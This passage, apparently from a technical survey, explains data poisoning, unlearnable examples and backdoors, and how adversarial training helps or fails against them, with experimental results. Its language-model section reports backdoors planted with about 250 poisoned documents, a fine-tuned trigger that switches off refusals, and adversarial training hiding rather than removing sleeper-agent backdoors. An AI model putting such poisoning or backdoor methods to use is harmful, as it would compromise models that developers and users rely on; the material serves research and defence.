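The min-max objective uses the training labels as given, so adversarial training makes the model's predictions robust even where the label is false. If an attacker relabels the point (0.6, 0.5) in the two-feature example as "negative" and the training budget is 0.2, the objective requires the model to output "negative" throughout the box around that point, where the first feature runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second from 0.3 to 0.7.

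The false label can also damage correctly labelled neighbours. The box around a genuine positive at (0.9, 0.4) runs from 0.7 to 1.1 in the first feature and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second, so it overlaps the box around the falsely labelled point. A flexible enough model could fit both points under ordinary training, but no model can give both answers in the overlap, so it loses some robustness on the genuine positive. A larger training budget makes the overlap bigger.

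Random labelling mistakes may be less of a problem. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which adversarial training made models more robust to noisy labels. One plausible reason is that training cannot easily fit a wrong label across the whole box of perturbed inputs around an example when most nearby examples have a different label. But an attacker can concentrate false labels where they do the most damage.

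### A guarantee when the labels are correct

The same paper makes the best case for adversarial training as a defence against poisoning. It considers an attacker who can alter the training inputs slightly but cannot change their labels. Human checking does little to stop this attacker, because an expert looking at the altered pictures will agree with every label.

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the original data distribution and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ the poisoned one, in which each input has moved by at most $\varepsilon$. Tao and colleagues' theorem is that, for any model,

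$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x'+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The left side is the average loss on clean data, which the developer wants to keep low but cannot measure on the poisoned set. Adversarial training on the poisoned data minimises the right side.

The proof uses the fact that if the attacker moved $x$ to $x'$ by no more than $\varepsilon$, then $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x'$, so the maximum on the right already covers it. For example, if the attacker moves (0.6, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.3), the box extending 0.2 in each direction from the poisoned point has the original at one corner. A model that is correct throughout the box must therefore be correct on the original, even though the developer never sees it.

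The theorem is useful in practice only under certain conditions:

- Every label is still correct.
- No input has moved further than $\varepsilon$, by the measure of distance that the developer uses in training.
- The training budget is at least $\varepsilon$.
- Training brings the worst-case loss on the poisoned data down to a low value, and this carries over from the training set to new data.

Even then, the result covers only the average loss on unaltered inputs.

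Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255. With ordinary training, accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.62 per cent to between 9.40 and 61.35 per cent. With PGD training at the same budget, accuracy was between 82.84 and 86.74 per cent, compared with 85.18 per cent for adversarial training on clean data. Adversarial training itself therefore caused nearly all the remaining loss. Adding random noise to the training images, which takes much less computation, helped very little.

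One of the most damaging poisons, and the crudest, adds the same random pattern to every image in a class, with a different pattern for each class. Making it took about six seconds, compared with more than five days for an earlier method. A network trained in the ordinary way on the poisoned images learned the patterns, apparently instead of the pictures themselves, and was 10.12 per cent accurate on clean images, no better than guessing. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 84.57 per cent.

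In tests with an $\ell_2$ poison budget of 0.5, training budgets between about 0.1 and 0.4 worked best, depending on the poison, so the training budget did not always have to match the poison budget. The kind of change allowed in training mattered more. In one experiment, each image consisted of a handwritten digit above a small photograph, and ordinary networks learned only the digit, which is easier. When the researchers scrambled the digits at test time, accuracy was about 49 per cent, which is guessing level. In earlier work, adversarial training with small changes to the whole image had made no difference. Because Tao and colleagues knew that the digit was the distraction, they could allow large changes to it and none to the photograph, and accuracy rose to about 90 per cent.

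### Unlearnable data

In much of the research on these poisons, the attacker is someone trying to protect their own data. A person who posts photographs, or a social media company that hosts them, can alter the images imperceptibly so that anyone who scrapes them and trains on them gets a useless model. Researchers often call such images unlearnable examples. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists four other names, including "delusive attacks" and "generalization attacks". In this setting, the scraper may be the one using adversarial training, to undo the protection.

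Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, found that ordinary adversarial examples work very well as poisoned training data. They took a network trained on clean images and used 250 steps of PGD to push every image of one class towards another, for example dogs towards "cat", while keeping the original label "dog". A new network trained on these images learns to associate faint cat-like patterns with the label "dog", and then classifies real cats as dogs. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that such alterations contain patterns useful for classification.

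In tests by Fowl and colleagues, poisoned training data cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.56 to 7.25 per cent. Adversarial training restored it to 83.01 per cent, while none of the six other defences they tried exceeded 25 per cent. They call the recovery incomplete because the model remains more than 11 points below one trained normally on clean data. They also cite an ImageNet network whose accuracy falls from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent under adversarial training even without poison. Newer robust ImageNet models lose far less, so overcoming the poison's protection of the data now means giving up less accuracy.

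These poisons work only if they cover nearly all the data. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images were clean, a network trained on the clean tenth alone was 82.30 per cent accurate, and adding the poisoned images raised this to 85.34 per cent. When half the images were clean, accuracy was 92.48 per cent without the poisoned images and 92.20 per cent with them. The poisoned images were close to useless for training but did little harm. Someone who controls a small part of a large dataset could not ruin a model this way.

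### Poisons designed to survive adversarial training

The success of adversarial training prompted researchers to look for poisons it could not remove. The simplest approach is to give the poison a larger budget than the training uses. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) used a poison budget of 32/255 against a training budget of 8/255. They argued that earlier poisons failed because they were made with ordinary networks and so consisted of non-robust features, which adversarial training discards. They therefore made theirs with an adversarially trained network, and always pushed a given class towards the same wrong class.

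On CIFAR-10, this poisoning cut clean accuracy from 85.14 to 56.52 per cent and accuracy under PGD from 51.71 to 0.57 per cent. A developer could easily miss the failure, because robust accuracy on the poisoned training images was above 95 per cent. With a training budget of 16/255, clean accuracy was 67.36 per cent, almost the same as without poison, although accuracy under PGD was still about 8 points lower. Raising the budget to match the poison's full 32/255 removed most of the damage, as expected from the theorem, but a network trained with that budget was only 34.50 per cent accurate even on clean data, too low to be usable.

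Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, kept the poison at the usual 8/255 and simulated the scraper's adversarial training while designing it. For each image they sought a change that would keep the loss low even after the scraper altered the image again. When the scraper trained at 4/255, the poison lowered accuracy from 89.51 to 48.16 per cent. This also relied on the scraper's training budget being smaller than the poison's. Fu and colleagues note that if the scraper's budget is at least as large, the scraper's alteration can cancel the poison, so the design cannot push the loss below its value on the clean image. The same step proves Tao and colleagues' theorem. The protection also fades if the scraper has clean data. With 80 per cent of the images protected and training at 4/255, accuracy was 88.09 per cent.

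Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, challenged the earlier view that a matching budget was a sufficient defence with a poison called EntF, for "entangled features". *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains that EntF works on a network's internal features, either pushing each image away from the centre of its own class or pulling it towards the centre of the nearest other class. Images of different classes then come to share features.

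*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a stronger poison, MI-UE, and compared it with nine others. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for some of these poisons, all with a budget of 8/255. "Error-minimising noise", the original unlearnable-examples method from 2021, makes each image so easy to fit that the network has little left to learn from it.

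| Poison | Ordinary training (%) | Trained at 2/255 (%) | Trained at 4/255 (%) | Trained at 6/255 (%) | Trained at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Fowl and colleagues | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| Fu and colleagues | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| EntF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
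| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

At equal budgets, the three older poisons have almost no effect, but EntF lowers accuracy by about 9 points and MI-UE by about 15. EntF has little effect on ordinary training, so it would not protect anyone from a scraper who trained in the usual way. MI-UE works at every budget in the table.

Zhu and colleagues built MI-UE on the idea that a good poison reduces mutual information, which here measures how much a network's features for a poisoned image reveal about its features for the clean one. Across the poisons they tested, those that reduced mutual information more tended to lower accuracy more. Mutual information is hard to minimise directly, so MI-UE makes the features of all images in a class as similar as possible and keeps the classes apart.

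Neither result contradicts the theorem, which bounds the clean loss but does not guarantee that the bound is low. If a poison makes the classes hard to separate robustly, the worst-case loss stays high however long the developer trains, and the bound is of little use. This seems the most likely explanation for EntF. A low loss on the training images may also not generalise to new ones, or PGD may miss the worst alterations. In each case, the condition that training must succeed is not met.

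*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar outcome for another poison. Adversarial training reached 74.5 per cent accuracy, 21.5 points below ordinary training on the original data. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by around 10 points even without poisoning, so the poison may account for only about half of that gap.

Adversarial training is also no longer the best defence against unlearnable data. Zhu and colleagues tested six defences designed specifically for such data. One, which relies on JPEG compression, raised accuracy above 80 per cent on all eight poisons tested, including MI-UE. Another reached 86.18 per cent on MI-UE, compared with 70.56 per cent for adversarial training at 8/255. Someone who poisons photographs to protect them cannot change the copies a scraper has already taken, so the poison has to withstand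 future defences as well as current ones.

### Poisons that lower robust accuracy

The theorem covers accuracy on unaltered inputs, but people usually choose adversarial training because they expect altered ones. In a second paper, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues showed that a poison can directly attack robust accuracy, which is accuracy on altered inputs. The poison meets the theorem's conditions on labels and budgets, but the theorem does not cover robust accuracy.

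The poison changes each training image so that its correct label becomes easier to predict. The earlier artificial problem, with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, shows why this is harmful. Normally, an attack of size 0.6 moves the weak features from 0.3 times the label to −0.3 times the label, so the model learns during adversarial training to avoid them. Suppose a poisoner with the same budget of 0.6 raises them to 0.9 in the training data. The simulated attack then lowers them only to 0.3, which still matches the correct label, so the model learns to rely on them. After release, the weak features are back at 0.3, and a real attack moves them to −0.3.

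On CIFAR-10, with both budgets at 8/255, this poison lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99 to 35.44 per cent. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17 to 88.07 per cent, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would think training had gone unusually well.

The remedy is a larger training budget. In the artificial problem, a budget of 0.9 reduces the poisoned weak features to zero, so using them no longer helps the model. Tao and colleagues prove that twice the poison budget is always enough to preserve the bound, provided that the attacker at test time has the same budget as the poisoner. The poisoner moves an input by at most $\varepsilon$ and the attacker moves the original by at most $\varepsilon$, so the attacked input is never more than $2\varepsilon$ from the poisoned one. In practice, training at 14/255 restored accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.63 per cent, with clean accuracy at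 80.00 per cent. The developer still has to suspect poisoning and guess its size, and finding a good budget means repeating a training run that takes a lot of compute.

This attack also requires the attacker to control most of the training data. When 80 per cent of the training images were clean, accuracy under PGD was 50.56 per cent, almost the same as without poisoning.

### Targeted poisoning and simulated poisons

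A bound on the average loss does not help much against targeted poisoning, because one failure barely changes the average. Targeted poisoning also takes less effort, since altering 1 per cent of the training images can be enough, even if all the labels stay correct.

The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, a wrong label $y_t$, and a set of training images $x_p$ to alter within a budget. The problem is then

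$$\min_{x_p}\; L\big(\theta(x_p),\,x_t,\,y_t\big)$$

where $\theta(x_p)$ stands for the weights that result from training on the altered data. In other words, the attacker wants the developer's own training to produce a model that gives the target the wrong label. Some attacks do this by making the altered images resemble the target in the network's internal features. Another, gradient matching, alters them so that learning them moves the weights in the direction that would mislabel the target.

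Geiping and colleagues kept the principle of adversarial training but changed the attack it simulates. For each batch of training images, their method works as follows:

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and images to use as targets.
2. Give the targets a wrong label, chosen as the most common label among the images to poison.
3. Run a few steps of a known poisoning attack, which alters the first group so that learning from it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
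4. Train on both groups together, using the original labels throughout.

The method repeatedly trains the model to learn from poisoned images without misclassifying the targets. The developer does not need clean data or knowledge of which image a real attacker has chosen. However, the method assumes that the original labels are correct, and the developer has to choose a perturbation budget, as in ordinary adversarial training.

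The researchers tested five attacks, some of them in more than one setting, with a newly chosen target in each of 20 trials. The four targeted attacks succeeded 69.5 to 100 per cent of the time against undefended models. Training on simulated versions of the same attack lowered their success rate to 15 per cent or less. Training on gradient matching alone kept all four at 10 per cent or less. Where possible, the attacker knew about the defence and prepared the poisons on a model trained in the same way.

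The next table compares defences in one difficult setting. The developer takes a ready-made network and retrains only its last layer on CIFAR-10 data, of which 1 per cent is poisoned with a budget of 16/255.

| Defence | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.97 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5 | 77.80 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 16/255 | 5 | 58.98 |
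| Simulated poisons, half of each batch | 70 | 89.83 |
| Simulated poisons, three quarters of each batch | 10 | 88.64 |
| Differentially private training, most noise | 85 | 69.78 |
| Filtering by nearest neighbours | 75 | 91.94 |
| Filtering by activation clusters | 0 | 91.34 |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 0 | 92.09 |

With ordinary adversarial training, only one attack in 20 succeeded, even though the training budget was half the size of the poison's. This protection had no theoretical guarantee, and clean accuracy fell by 14 points. Training on simulated poisons protected nearly as well and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. Both methods took roughly five times as long as undefended training.

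Two of the filters beat them both. Geiping and colleagues explain that this setting suits filters because the poisoned images cluster tightly around the target. They also told the filters exactly how many images were poisoned, which a real developer would not know. When they trained a network from scratch, simulated poisons protected it much better than filtering did. With only 20 trials, a difference of one or two successes means little, but the gap between 100 and 10 per cent is clear.

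### Defences that act on the data

Adversarial training leaves the poisoned data in place and is meant to let the model learn safely from it. Other defences are designed to keep bad data out or limit how much any one item can affect the model.

The most direct defence against data poisoning is to check where the data came from. A developer can record each item's source, prefer sources that outsiders cannot edit, and check files against a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a system learns from its users, as a spam filter does, the developer can also limit how much one account contributes. These measures work against false labels as well as altered inputs, but they cannot show that the source was honest. They are also hard to apply to billions of pages from the open web.

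Filtering removes suspicious items after the data is collected. A typical filter passes the training images through a network, compares the internal features of images that share a label, and removes those that form a separate group or stand out along some direction. This assumes that only a small share of the data is poisoned. If the attacker has altered every image in a class, the filter has no clean images in that class for comparison. An attacker who knows how the filter measures oddness can also design poisoned images that score low.

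Differentially private training limits each example's influence by capping its gradient and adding random noise to the weight updates. In principle, this should weaken any poison that relies on a few examples. Results so far are poor, as the table above shows. Against Fowl and colleagues' poisons, which alter every example, it recovered only 24.61 per cent accuracy.

Certified aggregation can prove that a limited number of poisoned items will not change a prediction. In a method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2021, the developer divides the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and chooses the class with the most votes. A poisoned item added to the dataset lands in one part and can affect only one model. Suppose 50 models vote on an image, with 35 for "dog", 10 for "cat" and 5 for other classes. Each corrupted model can at most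 switch a vote from "dog" to "cat", which narrows the lead of 25 by two. After 12 switches "dog" still leads by 23 to 22, so no 12 added items, however extreme or badly labelled, can change the answer.

The proof relies on training each model on only a fiftieth of the data, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, that is 1,000 images per model. The vote withstands unlimited changes to a few items, including false labels, but gives no protection if the attacker has altered the whole dataset. Tao and colleagues' 2021 theorem covers the opposite case, in which every item may be changed slightly, but it fails with false labels. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to decide which kind of attacker is more likely.

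## Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model before deployment and activates later with a trigger. Unlike targeted poisoning, it works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger, so the attacker needs access first to the training data, weights or code and later to the input.

In experiments, adversarial training has sometimes removed a backdoor almost completely and sometimes made one more effective. It seems a natural defence because a trigger is a change to the input, and the training teaches a model to keep its answer when the input changes. The effect depends largely on whether the changes used in training resemble the trigger.

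### Triggers and labels

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, divide triggers for image classifiers into two groups. A patch trigger replaces a small area of the image:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

Here $x$ is the image and $t$ is the trigger pattern. The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The best-known attack of this kind, BadNets, uses a patch such as a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard.

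A whole-image trigger changes the entire picture, usually faintly. The blended attack mixes a second picture $t$ into the original $x$, giving $\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha t$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the trigger might be a barely visible Hello Kitty. The WaNet attack instead bends the image slightly.

Attackers also differ in how they label the poisoned training images. In mislabelled poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes and labels them all as the target class. A network would struggle to fit these labels without learning the trigger. In correctly labelled poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so someone who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. This attack is weaker, because the network can classify the images from their normal content and ignore the trigger. To counter this, the label-consistent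 attack also adds adversarial perturbations to the poisoned images, which make their normal content less useful for training.

### Why the usual scores miss a backdoor

Clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor because the test images contain no triggers. Robust accuracy can also miss one because it measures accuracy only under changes within the stated budget, and a trigger may change a few pixels by far more than that budget allows.

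Suppose the two-feature classifier from the first section gets a third feature, which is 0 in all normal data. An attacker takes some positive inputs, sets their third feature to 1, labels them "negative" and adds them to the training set. Training might then produce weights of (2, −1, −3) instead of (2, −1, 0). The table compares the two models on the same five test inputs as before. Attack success is the share of the three positive inputs that become "negative" when the third feature is set to 1.

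| Measure | Clean model (%) | Backdoored model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80 | 80 |
| Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | 60 | 60 |
| Attack success with the trigger | 0 | 100 |

The backdoored model is somewhat more fragile, because an attacker can use the third feature as well. With a budget of 0.2, its robust accuracy is 20 per cent, while the clean model's is still 60 per cent. But a developer who has only the backdoored model has nothing to compare it with and may conclude that the task is hard.

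The poisoning theorem of Tao, Feng and colleagues does not help here either, because it covers accuracy only on inputs without a trigger.

### Evidence that adversarial training helps the attacker

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with PGD adversarial training. They added a small patch to 5 per cent of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels correct. The perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 8/255.

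| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has typical clean and robust accuracy for this kind of training, but its backdoor almost always works.

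Adversarial training also let the attacker poison less of the data and use smaller triggers. When only 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images carried the patch, the attack succeeded 15.2 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 88.9 per cent after adversarial training. At the original poisoning rate, the success rate of a single-pixel trigger rose from 31.1 to 69.8 per cent. A method with provable robustness also raised the backdoor success rate, from 81.8 to 100 per cent when 0.5 per cent of the data was poisoned.

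Weng and colleagues explain this through robust features, the patterns that survive small alterations. An ordinary network can recognise the target class from many faint patterns, so it relies little on the trigger. Adversarial training leaves the network with fewer of those patterns to use. A trigger such as a bright patch survives the simulated attack and appears only with one label, so the network learns to rely on it. In support of this account, maps of the pixels that most influenced the networks' answers showed that the adversarially trained network depended more on large, recognisable features.

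One of their tests seems to contradict the explanation. They describe a trigger that removed the blue from a few pixels as non-robust, but it also worked better after adversarial training, with success rising from 33.5 to 72.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. However, removing the blue often changes a pixel's value by much more than 8/255, so the trigger may be robust in the mathematical sense even though people hardly notice it.

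NeurIPS accepted the paper but wanted a narrower claim. Its published meta-review (NeurIPS, 2020) questioned whether the results showed a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness. The experiments seemed to show that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers more readily when the poisoned images have correct labels. The labels matter because, in Gao and colleagues' tests, mislabelled patch triggers already succeeded 98.5 to 100 per cent of the time against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which leaves adversarial training little room to raise their success rate.

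### The type and size of the training changes

Gao and colleagues thought the earlier result depended on the kind of adversarial training. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with several budgets and kinds of change. In spatial training, for example, the simulated attacker shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The next table covers a checkerboard patch.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
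|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82 | 100 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 12/255 | about 80 | 100 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | about 70 | near 0 |
| Spatial, adversarial | 84.21 | 3.03 |
| Spatial, random | 83.68 | 44.98 |

In networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, backdoor success rose with the budget up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues' work would suggest, and then collapsed. The collapse is hard to explain, since a change of 16/255 is far too small to erase a black-and-white checkerboard. Clean accuracy also fell heavily when this happened. Spatial training did much better, probably because moving pixels distorts the checkerboard, so the network never learns to depend on its exact form. Random movements that reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount protected much less, so choosing the worst movement matters.

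Against the blended Hello Kitty trigger, however, $\ell_\infty$ training worked better than spatial training. Training against $\ell_\infty$ changes of only 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 98.47 to 4.56 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 87.17 per cent, while spatial training left the success rate at around 80 per cent. A faint pattern over the whole image is much closer to the changes that $\ell_\infty$ training simulates. Every kind of adversarial training in the study defeated the WaNet attack.

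A developer does not know which trigger to expect, so the researchers combined the two methods, applying a spatial change and then an $\ell_\infty$ change of 2/255. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average backdoor success rate fell from 97.24 to 2.44 per cent, and no attack exceeded 6 per cent. Clean accuracy fell from 94.41 to 81.60 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate was 5.46 per cent, but one random blended trigger still worked 22.88 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points.

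In a longer journal version from 2023, Gao, Wu and colleagues found that the combined method only partly removed a patch backdoor when 5 or 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned, though they consider such high rates unrealistic. A trigger of faint wavy stripes still succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time. Making the training changes one-tenth random recovered about 1 or 2 points of clean accuracy with little loss of protection.

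Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker simulated the developer's adversarial training and searched for small changes to the training images that would make the finished model respond to a trigger. The attack succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time against $\ell_\infty$ training at 8/255.

That is weak evidence of security. The attack reached at most 48.68 per cent even against ordinary training, and Gao and colleagues suspect it failed because the search problem is so hard to solve. They also ran it against plain $\ell_\infty$ training, not the combined method. The adaptive attack was much less effective than a simple patch, with which Weng and colleagues had already reached 99.9 per cent at the same budget.

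The two studies mostly agree that training against small $\ell_\infty$ changes, the standard method, can strengthen patch backdoors, and that training with changes that damage the trigger can remove them. Adversarial robustness therefore does not always make a model easier to backdoor, but the standard method carries that risk. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, still write that adversarial training cannot defend against backdoors if the original training data is poisoned.

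### A theory of when the defence works

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, describe a theoretical setting in which adversarial training defeats a backdoor. The poisoned examples are mislabelled, and the trigger does not change an input's true label.

Backdoors are possible when a type of model has "memorization capacity", meaning that it can classify all normal data correctly and still attach arbitrary labels to inputs that never normally occur. The capacity is the number of separate sets of such inputs that it can label freely. For example, if inputs have three features but normal inputs vary in only two, an attacker can use the third. For linear classifiers with $d$ features whose normal data occupy only $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. No backdoor attack of this kind can succeed if the available triggers give a capacity of zero. An attack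 exists whenever the capacity is at least one, and a capacity of $k$ allows $k$ different triggers at once.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so poison can work even when it makes up a tiny share of a very large training set. The attacker may not need to know what normal data look like, because in a linear model with many more features than the data use, a random direction usually makes a good trigger.

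Suppose the developer defends the model by training with a perturbation set that lets the third feature move by 1. The clean input (0.6, 0.5, 0) has the label "positive", and the poisoned input (0.6, 0.5, 1) has the label "negative". The perturbation set allows either input to be changed into the other, so no model can classify both correctly under attack. If the training set contains many such pairs, the worst-case loss stays high for any model, and the developer can tell that something is wrong. If the worst-case loss becomes low, the model must be ignoring the trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, the developer ends up with either a model that resists the backdoor or a reason to reject the training set.

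The proof assumes that the perturbation set contains the trigger and that the developer can find the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Neither assumption holds when the trigger is a bright patch and the model is a neural network trained against small $\ell_\infty$ changes. In a test on MNIST, the worst-case training loss rose with the share of poisoned images, as the theory predicts, and the networks with a low training loss also had a low worst-case loss on test images. The paper leaves open how far this carries over to deep learning in general.

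### Triggers combined with small perturbations

An attacker can also plant a backdoor that imitates the results of adversarial training. *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and colleagues, 2021) describes AdvTrojan, an attack in which the infected model fails only when an input contains both a trigger and a small adversarial perturbation.

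| Input | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model | Model with a standard backdoor | Model infected by AdvTrojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Small perturbation | Wrong | Mostly right | Wrong | Mostly right |
| Trigger | Right | Right | Attacker's class | Right |
| Both | Wrong | Mostly right | Attacker's class | Wrong |

To build the infected model, the attacker first trains an ordinary, fragile classifier. The infected model then learns to label both clean and perturbed images correctly when the trigger is absent, as in adversarial training. When the trigger is present, it learns to copy the fragile classifier, including its wrong answers on perturbed images, so it is no longer robust. The attacker can therefore compute perturbations on the fragile classifier and never needs to query the deployed model.

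The infected models scored almost the same as adversarially trained ones on clean images and on images altered by PGD. A buyer who checked both clean and robust accuracy would accept such a model, and might even prefer it because it appeared robust. In most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the attack succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time when the trigger and perturbation were combined. Anyone who downloads a supposedly robust model is exposed to this attack, unlike a developer who trains on clean data.

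### Language models

A trigger for a language model can be any word or phrase, and the behaviour it activates can be anything the model can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

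The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data. In Manoj and Blum's theory, developed for much simpler models, the attack's success also depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

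Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on whether the backdoor worked. In a separate experiment, extended training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release. Producing gibberish is also a simpler behaviour than, for example, sabotaging code.

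Adversarial training for language models relies on finding prompts that make the model misbehave. If the attacker's trigger is an unusual phrase, the search may never find it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that adversarial training can hide a backdoor without removing it.

Clean data can sometimes make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these examples, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written without the German instruction and for users with other names or no name. The model answered in German 72.0 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned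 Michael, and never on the prompts without that name.

The effect also appeared in other experiments:

| Experiment | Poisoned data alone (%) | With clean data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German to prompts mentioning Michael | 0 | 72.0 |
| Misaligned answers under a prompt that asks the model to game its tests | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Patched digits that a classifier reads as 7 | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The last row covers only the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which never carried the trigger patch in training. The poisoned training images were digits from 0 to 4 with the patch. When those digits carried the patch in the test, the network classified almost all of them as 7, with or without the extra clean images. Adding the clean images therefore made the network respond to the trigger more widely.

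Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data alone is ambiguous. The name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and attributing it to the task takes a smaller change in the weights. Clean examples contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple regression model:

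$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $L$ is the share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out, $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ is the number of clean ones. The value $q$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constant $a$ represents the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and $c$ represents its resistance to linking the behaviour with the trigger. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to about 76 per cent.

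As the formula implies, unrelated clean data helped the attack much less. In the misalignment experiment, mathematics problems did not strengthen it, and general instructions strengthened it slightly. In the German experiment, the attack still needed about 500 poisoned examples, however much clean data there was.

These results come from small models and data the researchers built for the purpose, and some larger sets of poisoned data worked without any clean data. Still, the results show that a developer who fine-tunes a test model on a suspicious batch and sees nothing unusual cannot conclude that the batch will be harmless when mixed with the rest of the training data.

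### Defences aimed at backdoors

Defences designed for backdoors look for the trigger, the parts of the network that respond to it, or the poisoned data. Developers use many of them after training, when they have a suspect model and perhaps a small set of clean data.

Trigger reconstruction tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the trained model. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, searches each class for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. If one class's patch is much smaller than the others, the developer suspects a backdoor and retrains the model on images that contain the patch but have their correct labels.

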